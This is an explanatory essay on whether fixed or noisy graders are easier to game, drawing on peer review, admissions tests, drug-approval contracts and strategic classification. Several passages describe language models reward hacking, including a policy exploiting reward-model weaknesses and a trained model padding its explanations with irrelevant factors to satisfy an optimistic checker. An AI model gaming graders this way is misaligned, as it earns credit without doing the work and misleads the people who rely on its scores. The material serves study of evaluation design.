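# Deterministic and noisy evaluators: which is easier for an optimizing agent to game?

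## What a deterministic evaluator is, and two ways to game a grader

An evaluator, or grader, assigns a score or a pass to a piece of work. It may be a teacher who marks essays, a program that runs tests on code, or a language model that scores another model's answers. A deterministic (or fixed) evaluator gives the same submission the same verdict every time, while a noisy one may give different verdicts. An agent, such as a student, a company seeking a certificate or an AI model in training, games an evaluator by raising the grade without raising the quality that the grade should measure. Agents can game both kinds of evaluator, but researchers disagree about which is harder to game, partly because they have different kinds of gaming in mind.

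Suppose a student's essay deserves 55 out of 100, and the pass mark is 60. The student submits it twenty times, unchanged, to an examiner who never recognises it and whose marks scatter around 55 with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each marking has about a 16% chance of a pass. Over twenty markings, the chance of at least one pass is about 97%, and the best mark will average about 64, nine points more than the essay deserves.

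Now suppose the student submits the same essay twenty times to a program that gives it 55. The mark is 55 every time, so resubmitting the essay gains nothing. But if the program's formula adds eight points to any essay over 3,000 words, a student who pads the essay past that length gets 63 on the first attempt and can do the same with every later essay. Submitting twenty different versions, one after another, may well show the student what the formula rewards.

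Some real examiners are erratic. In *Assessing the assessors*, Hasan and Jones (2024) asked nine examiners at a UK dental school to re-mark essays nine weeks after the first marking, and only one arrived at the same grade category. By contrast, *An Investigation into the Self-Consistency of Raters* (2022) found that most of 94 raters were highly self-consistent when they scored 25 essays twice, a few weeks apart, for a national examination in Pakistan. That study measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which mainly tracks whether a rater's two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a rater who became five points harsher on every essay would still look consistent.

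### The three parts of a grade

The grade g on a submission x is a sum:

g(x) = q(x) + b(x) + ε

Here q(x) is the submission's true quality. The systematic error, b(x), is tied to some feature of the submission and recurs whenever that feature does, like the bonus for length. The noise, ε, is random error that averages zero and is drawn anew at each grading. Among submissions of equal quality, it does not depend on their other features.

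JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, makes the same distinction. Over repeated measurements, systematic error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", while random error varies unpredictably. If an operator grades one submission many times, the average score settles at q(x) + b(x). The scatter around that average is noise, so the operator can measure noise using only the grader. The difference between the average and the true quality q(x) is systematic error, and measuring it takes some independent knowledge of q(x).

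If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error of one grading is b(x)² + σ². Averaging n independent gradings reduces this to b(x)² + σ²/n. A deterministic evaluator sets σ² to zero but leaves b(x)² unchanged. Sunstein (2022) similarly argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms benefit public agencies by eliminating unwanted variability in decisions, but can still encode discrimination from the data behind them.

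A pass-or-fail grader errs by accepting work that should fail (a false positive) or rejecting work that should pass (a false negative). Either error can be random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) applies this distinction to the automated graders used to train language models. It defines an error as random if, given the correct verdict, the error is independent of the question and the answer, and as systematic if it is a function of them.

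Real errors can combine noise with predictable bias, as a tired grader's do. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Wang found that work graded later in a sequence tends to receive lower grades and less polite comments. The university's grading software sorts submissions by surname by default, so students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100, according to The Hechinger Report. A student who could choose a place in the queue could exploit this bias.

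Whether an error counts as noise can also depend on what the agent controls. Times Higher Education's *Examiners give hugely different marks* describes a study in which six assessors ranked 20 student assignments, and nine of the assignments were ranked both best and worst, depending on the assessor. An examiner's severity is noise if the student is assigned an examiner at random for each submission, but it is a systematic error if the student can choose the examiner.

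### Deterministic, accurate, transparent, automated

A grader can be deterministic without being right, having a rule that everyone can see, or being a machine, though people often use "deterministic" as if it implied all three.

A deterministic grader can be inaccurate, and it repeats its errors whenever it receives the same input. A reward model, for example, is a neural network that engineers fit to examples of good and bad responses so that it can score new ones. As normally run, it always gives the same text the same score, but that score is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated graders, cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers in a test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Simple rule-based programs also make errors. The survey reports an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics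 checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. One of the benchmark's faults was a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the tasks and the grading, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model.

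Automated evaluators are not always deterministic either. A language-model judge writes its verdict word by word, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most self-consistent judge on a benchmark of chat answers, but it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews earlier retest studies, in which same-verdict rates were above 95% at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1. The operator can therefore remove much of this noise by lowering the temperature.

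Lowering a judge's temperature does not make its scores correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, ran eleven judges at temperature 0 and at 0.7. One judge became fully deterministic at 0, but no judge's average severity moved by more than 9 points in 1,000 between the settings. The audit concluded that the scores were precise but "wrong in a judge-specific direction". This is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small judges score every response three times, separates agreement between runs from agreement with human raters.

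An evaluator can be deterministic without being transparent, as with a secret answer key, which is fixed but hidden from the candidate. Opacity means that the agent doesn't know the rule, even if the rule never changes. This looks like randomness to the candidate, but a leak can reveal a hidden rule and cannot reveal the next draw of noise. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, dismiss secrecy as a practical defence partly because information about a rule tends to get out.

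Instead, they study randomized rules, among others. The designer publishes a set of possible rules, promises to pick one at random, and makes the draw only after the agents have acted. For example, an examiner might announce ten possible questions and draw three on the day of the exam. The randomness is deliberate, and the candidates know the odds. If the designer makes a new draw for each submission, an agent with many attempts can keep submitting until it gets a favourable rule, much as it would keep submitting until it got a lucky grade. If one draw applies to all attempts, the rule is fixed from then on and is unknown only until somebody works it out.

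A panel of human graders is both noisy and biased. Averaging their marks reduces the noise from their disagreements but not the errors they share. For example, if every grader works through the pile in alphabetical order and marks later work more harshly, the average still includes the full penalty on late surnames.

### Lottery gaming and targeted gaming

The student with twenty copies of one essay was lottery gaming, which means gaining from a grader's noise by submitting repeatedly, or submitting many variants, and keeping the best result. This requires no insight into the grader, only multiple attempts and a rule that the best one counts. A win does not carry over to the next essay, whose score again depends on its true quality and luck.

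Making repeated attempts is not always gaming. Engineers often report "pass@k", the chance that an AI system produces at least one correct solution in k tries. If the grader is accurate, the best of twenty different attempts deserves its higher grade because it really is better than a typical one. Repeated attempts become gaming when their grades differ only because of the grader's random errors.

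Targeted gaming means finding a systematic error in the grader and triggering it on purpose. Unlike a lucky mark, the gain can be repeated by anyone who knows about the error. The student who padded the essay gamed the grader this way. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, saw the same behavior in a language model that they trained to explain access-control decisions. One of their checkers gave credit when the cited reasons were sufficient to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. Late in training, the model was citing eight factors when three were enough.

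On a fixed grader, blind trial and error can turn into targeted gaming without anyone understanding the flaw. If an agent submits many variants of equal quality and keeps the top scorer, it is selecting for high b(x), because the variants' scores differ only in b(x). It can then reuse whatever the top scorer contained.

### How grades become training

A grader may shape an AI model as well as judge it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is a policy, meaning a distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Each training step samples several responses, grades them, and adjusts the policy to make the better-graded ones more likely.

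The two main versions differ in where the grade comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, people compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their hidden quality scores:

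P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means that people choose A about 73% of the time. The fitted reward model then scores the policy's responses during training. The training objective also penalizes drifting far from the starting model, because a policy trained only to maximize the score may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automated check replaces the reward model. It compares a final answer with a key or runs a program against tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents the change as an attempt to prevent that kind of exploitation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines RLVR by its "deterministic, programmatically checkable" rewards, but the term is used more loosely than that. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, for example, also counts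 checks that a language model performs.

A common training method scores each response relative to others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four passes, it gets about +1.7 and the three failures get about −0.6 each, so training makes the passing response more likely and the failures less likely. If all four pass, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The calculation uses only the verifier reward, which is the score from the grader in use, and not the true reward, which is the score the work deserves. Training therefore reinforces a false positive as strongly as it would a correct answer.

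The grader in RLHF is usually deterministic, and the grader in RLVR can be noisy. RLHF starts from noisy human comparisons, but the policy usually trains against a reward model, which is a fixed function. Noise in the finite set of comparisons affects how the reward model is fitted and so becomes systematic error in its scores. An RLVR system that uses a language-model judge at high temperature is noisy, despite the "verifiable rewards" in its name.

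Training also gives the policy far more attempts than any student could make. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 responses at each of up to 500 steps, for up to 128,000 gradings in one modest experiment. If some feature of the responses keeps earning reward, training makes that feature more common, even if the policy has no intention to cheat.

### Three positions and where they part

The case for fixed graders is that an agent gains nothing by trying again or arguing, because the verdict never varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls compilers and test suites the gold standard because a model "cannot game [them] through persuasion", and Anthropic also recommends deterministic graders where possible. The case for random graders comes largely from strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects can, with some effort, change their features to be accepted.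 The argument is that agents who know a fixed cutoff know exactly what to fake, while a randomized rule can make faking not worth the effort. The third view, which Gupta and Joshi reach from their survey, is that the amount of noise matters less than whether the agent can find and reproduce the grader's errors.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each assumes a different agent. Four questions bring the assumptions out.

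- **Can the agent resubmit?** With a single attempt it may be lucky, but it has no way to farm the luck.
- **Can it learn the rule?** Publication and leaks will teach it, and so will enough graded attempts. A flaw that nobody ever comes across pays nobody.
- **Does manipulation cost it anything?** Randomization deters by shrinking the gain below the cost. Students pay for test preparation in time and money; a language model pays close to nothing for a padded sentence.
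- **Can it reproduce the error?** This is a separate matter from knowing the rule. A trigger is a feature of a response that makes a grader accept it whether or not it is correct. An agent may know of a trigger and be unable to produce it, and a policy in training can come to produce one constantly without any account of why it works.

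## The case for fixed graders: noise rewards repeated attempts

The main argument for fixed graders is that noisy ones reward repeated attempts. With a noisy grader, an applicant whose work deserves to fail can keep trying until it passes, or report only the best of several scores. If the reward for passing is large enough, it may be worth submitting even work that the applicant knows is worthless.

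### Trying again until the work passes

If a noisy grader passes a piece of bad work with probability p at each attempt, independently of the other attempts, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt passes with probability p = 0.1, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one pass. Suppose each attempt costs 50 and a pass is worth 1,000. An applicant who keeps trying until the work passes needs 1/p = 10 attempts on average, and so spends an average of 500 to gain 1,000. Collectors make the same bet when they resubmit coins and trading cards in the hope of a higher grade.

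A limit on attempts reduces this profit but doesn't remove it. Each attempt has an expected profit of 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50, however many have already failed. An applicant who may try at most ten times, and who stops after a pass, makes about 6.5 attempts on average and expects to gain about 326 instead of 500. The operator would have to raise the fee above 100 or lower the chance of an undeserved pass below 5% to make even the first attempt unprofitable.

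### Resubmission in peer review

Computer science conferences give authors a similar choice, except that the main drawback of another attempt is delay. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) raises the worry that authors will submit premature work and, after a rejection, resubmit it with minor changes until a noisy review lets it through. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) works out when this strategy benefits authors.

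In their basic model, a prestigious conference announces how good a paper's reviews must be for acceptance. The author, who knows the paper's true quality, then submits it either to the conference or to a second venue that accepts everything. Publication is worth 1 in the second venue and V, a number above 1, in the conference. If the conference rejects the paper, the author faces the same choice in the next round, with new reviewers. Each round of delay multiplies the value of publication by η, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient authors.

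Let P be the chance that the conference accepts the paper in any one round. An author who tries the conference once and then falls back on the second venue can expect PV + (1 − P)η. An author who goes straight to the second venue gets 1. Trying the conference is therefore worthwhile if

P > (1 − η) / (V − η)

With V = 5 and η = 0.7, which Zhang and colleagues use in many of their examples, the bound is about 7%. If the conference were twice as valuable, the bound would be about 3%.

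Because these authors already know how good their papers are, they learn nothing from a rejection. Anyone who finds it worthwhile to submit once will therefore resubmit until the conference accepts. Authors submit every paper above a certain quality, and only those, and all of them eventually get in. Zhang and colleagues call this cutoff a de facto threshold. At the threshold, the chance of acceptance equals the bound. In the 7% example, the conference rejects a borderline paper 93% of the time, but an author who persists gets it in after about 14 rounds on average.

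The de facto threshold is usually lower than the standard the conference announces. With one review per round and normally distributed reviewer error, the difference in this example is about 1.5 standard deviations of that error. A conference must therefore announce a higher standard than the one it wants to enforce. This happens only when the prize is large. If V is below 2 and authors are impatient enough, the bound rises above 50%, and noise discourages authors whose papers are just good enough.

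Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the number of resubmissions doesn't change which papers these authors send. Every round offers the same gamble, a chance P of the prize in return for one round's delay. A limit reduces how often an author can take the gamble but doesn't affect whether it is worth taking. An author with a 10% chance should take it whether one round remains or twenty. The limit saves reviewers' time, but it also shuts out some good papers through bad luck. With at most three rounds, a paper with a 30% chance in each would miss out about a third of the time.

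Reducing the noise works better. The gap between the announced and de facto thresholds is proportional to the size of the reviewers' errors. With smaller errors, the chance of acceptance also rises more steeply with quality, so papers above the threshold get in sooner. In a version of the model where papers are either good or bad and each round has three reviewers, raising each reviewer's accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the average number of reviews per paper from about 6.7 to 3.4. Perfect reviewers would cut it to 1.5, because authors would never submit the bad half of the papers and the good half would need only one round. Using more than three reviewers rarely helps.

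Real authors often misjudge their own papers. When Zhang and colleagues simulated authors who were unsure of their papers' quality, those authors learned from rejections, and some gave up. In these simulations, the conference could also save reviewing time by keeping a paper's old reviews and counting them alongside the new ones. Authors then have less incentive to resubmit, even if each reviewer is as noisy as before, because one lucky set of reviews no longer decides the outcome alone.

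### Keeping the best score

When a noisy grader gives scores, the average gain from reporting only the highest grows with the number of attempts. If the submissions have the same quality and the noise is normally distributed, the best score will exceed that quality by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two submissions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Each further attempt adds less than the one before. A developer who enters many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best result gets the same kind of boost.

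Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, apply this to students who may take a two-part university admissions test twice. They compare two common rules. Under "single-sitting", the university counts the student's best complete attempt. Under "superscoring", it combines the best mathematics score with the best verbal score, even if they come from different days. Both rules inflate scores, but superscoring inflates them more because the student can keep a lucky mathematics score from one day and a lucky verbal score from another. For example, if each section's noise has a standard deviation of 30 points and the student is equally well prepared both times, single-sitting adds about 24 points to the total on average and superscoring adds about 34.

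In the model, cheaper retakes also lead students to prepare less for the first attempt. Superscoring can reduce their preparation further, because they keep a good section score once they have it. But superscoring also helps some able students who can't prepare for both subjects at once, and who would not take the test if they couldn't tackle one subject at a time.

Richer students can retake tests more easily. In a simulation of 10,000 students based on 2025 data from the College Board, which runs the SAT, 95% of the richest fifth retook the test under superscoring, compared with 47% of the poorest fifth. The simulated university wrongly rejected 76% of the poorest students whose ability put them in the top 5%. Ling and colleagues blame superscoring, which lets richer students benefit from noise and so raises the admission cutoff. But the rejection rate was also 76% under single-sitting,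 so superscoring itself can't explain it. The rate also seems to be based on only about 25 simulated students.

Unlike many kinds of gaming, this is easy to correct if the university knows how many times each student took the test, because the average gain from luck is predictable. When Ling and colleagues subtracted that gain from the scores, the rejection rate for the poorest top students fell from 76% to 52%. Combining each student's best and worst scores instead lowered the rate only to 64%. Neither correction reduces the cost of preparation for poor students.

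### Applying with worthless work

Noise can attract applicants who know that their work is bad. If the grader passes worthless work with probability α, a pass is worth R and applying costs C, a worthless application is profitable on average when

αR > C

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with drug approval. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that leads to approval 5% of the time if the drug is useless and 80% of the time if it works. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial is just as accurate, the same company gains $40 million on average. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and all the companies apply, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

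Bates and colleagues then considered three simplified versions of the approval rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The strictest requires success in two trials. The second requires one trial with a stronger result. The loosest allows two trials and accepts success in either, so the repetition formula applies with n = 2. The table shows the expected profit from testing a placebo, assuming total trial costs of $50 million.

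| Rule | Chance of approving a placebo | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial, stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

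The FDA exercises more judgment than any of these rules allows, and the loosest rule is looser than the agency's normal practice. The assumed cost is also low, since some estimates put the average above $250 million. Bates and colleagues chose a low figure because a bluffing company would prefer small, cheap trials. But even at $250 million, a placebo would be profitable under the loosest rule if approval were worth $10 billion.

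Bates and colleagues propose keeping the average reward for a worthless product at or below the cost of applying. For a simple yes-or-no approval, this means a false-positive rate no higher than C/R, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. If approval is worth 50 times the cost of the trial, the limit is 2%. If it is worth only five times the cost, the limit is 20%, so the usual 5% standard is stricter than deterrence requires and rejects some effective drugs unnecessarily. They prove that, for a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants, the contracts with the best worst-case result are exactly those that meet this condition.

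A company might try to get around such a contract by collecting data until the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how a regulator can prevent this. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, built so that a worthless product's average score is at most 1 no matter when the company stops. The chance that such a product ever reaches a given score *a* is then at most 1/*a*. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator can safely offer $1 billion for a score of 100, because a worthless product will reach it at most 1% of the time. The data are still noisy, but the company can't expect to profit by continuing to test a worthless product, because each new result is added to the old evidence instead of replacing it.

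These contracts deter companies that are certain their product doesn't work, but a company that only suspects this may still apply. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) models companies that each have a private estimate of the chance that their product doesn't work. In the $100 million example, a company that puts this chance at 90% has a 12.5% chance of approval, and so expects to gain $2.5 million. It would stay out only if it put the chance above 93%. The paper suggests offering a menu of tests with different costs, rewards and standards, designed so that companies with less promising products choose the stricter tests. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also gives companies private beliefs, and reports that public data on drug approvals support its model.

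### When more applications make the grader noisier

Human graders may become less accurate as submissions increase. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model an elite journal that publishes a fixed share of all papers. Authors submit if the chance of acceptance times the value of publication exceeds the cost of submitting. If publication is worth five times that cost, they submit when they think their chance is above 20%. Noisier reviews help weaker papers at the expense of stronger ones, so more authors submit. Editors then have to overwork their best reviewers or recruit less accurate ones, which makes reviews even noisier.

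*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. This growth may not make reviews much noisier. NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, although the conference was about five times larger in 2021 than in 2014.

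Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* They imagine a scheme in which authors volunteer to let a lottery reject some papers before review, so that reviewers can judge the rest more carefully. In their main examples, reviewing 10% fewer papers would reduce noise by 57%, but their estimate from the review scores of ICLR, another large conference, implies a reduction of less than 1%. They treat this estimate as a lower bound, partly because ICLR also increased the number of reviews per paper, which hides some of the extra noise. Even so, between 2017 and 2025 the number of papers grew more than twentyfold, while disagreement between individual reviewers rose only from 0.096 to 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vicious circle is probably real, but it looks weak at these conferences.

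### What a fixed grader leaves open

Noise also hurts applicants with good work, who may need several attempts to get the result they deserve. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that matches the NeurIPS experiments and accepts about a quarter of its papers. It accepted only 51% of the papers ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, but also accepted 5% of those in the bottom half. A good paper with a constant 51% chance would fail three times in a row about 12% of the time. An operator who bans retries to stop applicants from resubmitting weak work until it passes by chance also punishes honest applicants. Limiting the number of papers per author can also exclude good work. When the simulation allowed each lead author only two papers, reviewers saved 24% of their time, but about 6% of the very best papers never reached them.

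With a fixed grader, good applicants don't depend on luck, but if it grades their work wrongly, resubmitting the same work won't help. A noisy grader might grade it correctly on another attempt.

The bigger problem is that the models that support fixed graders mostly leave out targeted gaming. In the drug-approval models, for example, a company can decide whether to run a trial, and sometimes when to stop it, but it cannot tamper with the results. These models show that noise has a drawback, but they can't show that a fixed grader is harder to game, because their applicants have no way to look for its errors.

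Real agents can look for a fixed grader's errors by submitting different versions of the same item. Suppose the grader wrongly passes one in ten versions of a bad item because those versions share some feature. At a fee of 50 per submission, the agent spends 500 on average to find a version that passes, the same as with the noisy grader. But if the agent can add that feature to other items, each of them will pass on the first attempt. Getting 100 bad items past the noisy grader costs 50,000 on average. Getting them past the fixed grader costs an average of 5,450, which is 500 for the first item and 50 for each of the other 99.

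The flaw could be far rarer and still do as much damage. If only one version in a thousand had the feature, the search would cost 50,000 on average and the whole batch 54,950, not much more than with the noisy grader. Other agents could then copy the feature without repeating the search. This depends on the error carrying over from one item to the next. If each error is specific to one item, the agent has to search again every time, and the fixed grader is no longer at a disadvantage.

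## The case for random graders: a known cutoff rewards manipulation

The argument for random graders is that a designer can use chance to make manipulation unprofitable. If an extra point only slightly raises the chance of passing, instead of turning a certain failure into a certain pass, manipulating the score to gain it may not be worth the effort.

### When manipulation pays

The argument comes from strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out as a game in *Strategic Classification*. In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school then selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

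In the game, the designer first publishes a rule. Each agent then decides whether to change their features, and both sides know how much effort a change takes. The designer wants to classify agents correctly by their original features, and the agents want to be accepted without too much effort. Changing a feature never makes an agent better qualified, so all test preparation counts as gaming in this model.

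Hardt and colleagues studied fixed rules. Braverman and Garg extended the game to rules where f(x) is the chance of acceptance for an agent with features x. If acceptance is worth 1 and moving from x to x' costs c(x, x'), the agent moves when

f(x') − f(x) > c(x, x')

With a fixed cutoff, crossing the line raises an agent's chance of passing from 0 to 1, so every agent who values passing more than the effort of crossing will cross. A random rule can make that increase smaller.

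In one example, people have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Each extra point means giving up a third of the value of acceptance. If the designer sets the cutoff at 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 raise their scores and are accepted. If the cutoff is 52, someone at 49 would have to give up the full value of acceptance to reach it, so they don't try. The designer now makes no mistakes, but the qualified people at 50 and 51 have to give up 2/3 and 1/3 of that value to get a result they already deserved.

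### Replacing the cutoff with a slope

A random rule is easy to add to this example, though Braverman and Garg don't work one out. Suppose the designer publishes three possible cutoffs, 49, 50 and 51, and picks one at random after the scores are in. The chance of acceptance is then 0 at 48, 1/3 at 49, 2/3 at 50 and 1 at 51. Each extra point costs 1/3 and adds at most 1/3 to the chance of acceptance, so nobody moves. With one person at each score, the rules compare as follows.

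| Rule | Expected errors | Costs paid by qualified people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff at 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed cutoff at 51 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 1/3 |
| Fixed cutoff at 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random cutoff from 49 to 51 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The random rule has the lowest total, but it isn't the most accurate. It accepts the unqualified person at 49 a third of the time and rejects the qualified person at 50 just as often. A designer should choose the fixed cutoff at 52 if they care only about accuracy, or if they give a unit of applicants' costs less than two thirds the weight of a wrong decision.

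Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the resources that qualified people spend manipulating their features. They prove that at least one of the most efficient rules leads nobody to manipulate their features. The proof assumes that looking less qualified takes no resources and that changing features in stages never takes fewer resources than changing them directly.

The proof takes any rule and builds a new one that accepts each person, without manipulation, with a probability equal to their chance of acceptance after their best move under the old rule, minus the cost of that move. With the fixed cutoff at 51, the person at 49 can gain certain acceptance at a cost of 2/3, a net gain of 1/3, so the new rule accepts them a third of the time. The person at 50 can do so at a cost of 1/3, so the new rule accepts them two thirds of the time. This is the random rule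 in the table. In general, qualified people lose no more in acceptance than they save in costs, and unqualified people get in no more often than before. The theorem fails if a unit of cost counts for less than a unit of accuracy, because the savings may then be worth less than the lost acceptances.

No other rule beats the random one in this example. To keep anyone from moving, a rule must keep the chances of passing at 49 and 50 within 1/3 of each other, so the expected errors at those two scores must add up to at least 2/3.

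### When randomness also improves accuracy

A fixed cutoff stops working when there is no room to raise it. In Braverman and Garg's simplest example, there are only two scores. Half of the people have a 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have a 2 and are qualified. Being accepted is worth 1, and moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equivalent to 0.5. If the designer accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 moves up. Every fixed rule therefore accepts everyone or nobody, and is right half the time. But if the designer always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 half the time, the gain from moving up is only 0.5, which is no more than the effort it takes. Nobody moves, and accuracy rises to 75%.

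The same thing happens on the 100-point scale if gaining a point takes only 0.01 units of effort. Anyone can then reach any cutoff with less than 1 unit, so the best fixed rule accepts everyone and is right about 51% of the time. A rule that accepts people with a chance equal to their score, such as 30% for a score of 30, gives no one a reason to raise their score and is right 75% of the time. If a point takes only 0.001 units, though, the best rule of this kind is right only about 53% of the time, because the chance of acceptance can barely rise with the score. Braverman and Garg prove that easier manipulation never allows a more efficient rule. This limits how much randomness can help against a language model in training, which can change its answers with almost no effort.

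Randomness can also separate people whom a fixed rule can't. Suppose that a third of the people are unqualified and have a score of 1, while the rest are qualified and have a 2 or a 3. Being accepted is worth 1. Moving from 1 to 2 takes no effort, but moving from either to 3 takes effort equivalent to 0.9. Braverman and Garg's rule always accepts a 3, never accepts a 2, and accepts a 1 with a 10% chance. People with a 2 move to 3 because they gain more than the effort takes away. People with a 1 would gain only 0.9, which equals the effort, so they stay. Accuracy is about 97%, against at most 67% for a fixed rule. But the effort of the qualified people who start with a 2 cancels the whole improvement, so the rule is exactly as efficient as accepting everyone.

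### Keeping the promise

A random rule deters manipulation only if applicants believe the designer will stick to it. Once the scores are in and nobody has manipulated them, the designer could apply a cutoff of 50 and make no mistakes. Using 49 or 51 would mean knowingly getting a decision wrong. But if applicants expect the designer to switch to 50, those at 48 and 49 will manipulate their scores.

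Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the designer can do better still by dropping the random rule after the agents have responded. They also point out that the law may require the same result for applicants with the same features. Where there are many designers, as in university admissions, each has little reason to keep using a random rule for the good of the others.

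Another proposal is to make the features noisy instead. A student can raise their expected exam score by cramming, but can't control how well they sleep the night before. In the two-score example, suppose unqualified people show a 2 half the time by luck, and qualified people always do. The designer can then use a fixed rule that accepts only a 2. An unqualified person already has a 50% chance of acceptance, and making it certain would cost 0.5, so nobody manipulates and accuracy is again 75%. The designer has no promise to break, because the true scores remain hidden. A regulator could keep them hidden by limiting the information that designers receive.

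Noise can also make a rule fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two groups that are equally qualified but have different manipulation costs. The best single cutoff is less accurate for the smaller group than for the larger one, whether the smaller group's costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody in either group manipulates, and the rule is equally accurate for both. Overall accuracy sometimes rises too.

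### Mixing two rules

Braverman and Garg's results apply to a single score. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, allow any number of features and any kind of fixed rule. The designer publishes a list of rules with their probabilities and draws a rule from it for each agent. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed rule, because the designer can put all the probability on one rule. Geary and Gouk argue that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule makes some errors and there are two equally good fixed rules with no best response in common.

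For example, suppose that qualified applicants have a genuine reference and work sample. Unqualified applicants have neither, but can fake each for 0.6. If the designer checks only references, or only work samples, every unqualified applicant fakes that document and gets in. If the designer tosses a coin to decide which to check, faking one document gives a 50% chance of acceptance for 0.6, and faking both guarantees acceptance for 1.2. Neither is worth it, so nobody fakes anything and the designer makes no errors.

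The proof of the general result also uses a coin toss between the two rules. Agents have to choose one response to the mixture, and it can be a best response to at most one of the rules. If it is a best response to the first, that rule makes as many errors as it would alone, while the second is applied to agents who prepared for the first. Geary and Gouk assume that the second rule therefore makes fewer errors than it would alone, which lowers the average error. If the response is a best response to neither rule, both make fewer errors.

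But this assumes that an agent's best response to a rule is also the one that harms the designer most. That is true of unqualified agents who fake their features, but not of qualified agents who have to do something to be accepted. Suppose that all applicants look alike, 90% are qualified, and nobody has either document yet. Each document costs 0.6 to obtain. If the designer always checks the same document, everyone obtains it and gets in, so 10% of decisions are wrong. If the designer tosses a coin to choose which document to check, nobody finds it worthwhile to obtain either, so everyone is rejected and 90% of decisions are wrong. Because the applicants look alike, no rule can do better than 10%, even though both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. Their result is most reliable where qualified agents already pass and where gaming both rules at once costs more than a pass is worth.

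Even when the coin toss works, it may not be necessary. In the first version of the example, a fixed rule that requires both documents would deter faking just as well, because faking both costs 1.2. Randomness helps in that version only if the designer can't check both documents.

### Random classifiers under attack

The same issue arises in research on adversarial attacks, where someone slightly alters an input, such as a few pixels of an image, so that a classifier mislabels it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved in their model that a random classifier can outperform any fixed one. On a standard set of small images, their random classifier was right 55% of the time under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a common defence called adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness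 of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that such classifiers were later found to be more vulnerable than researchers first claimed.

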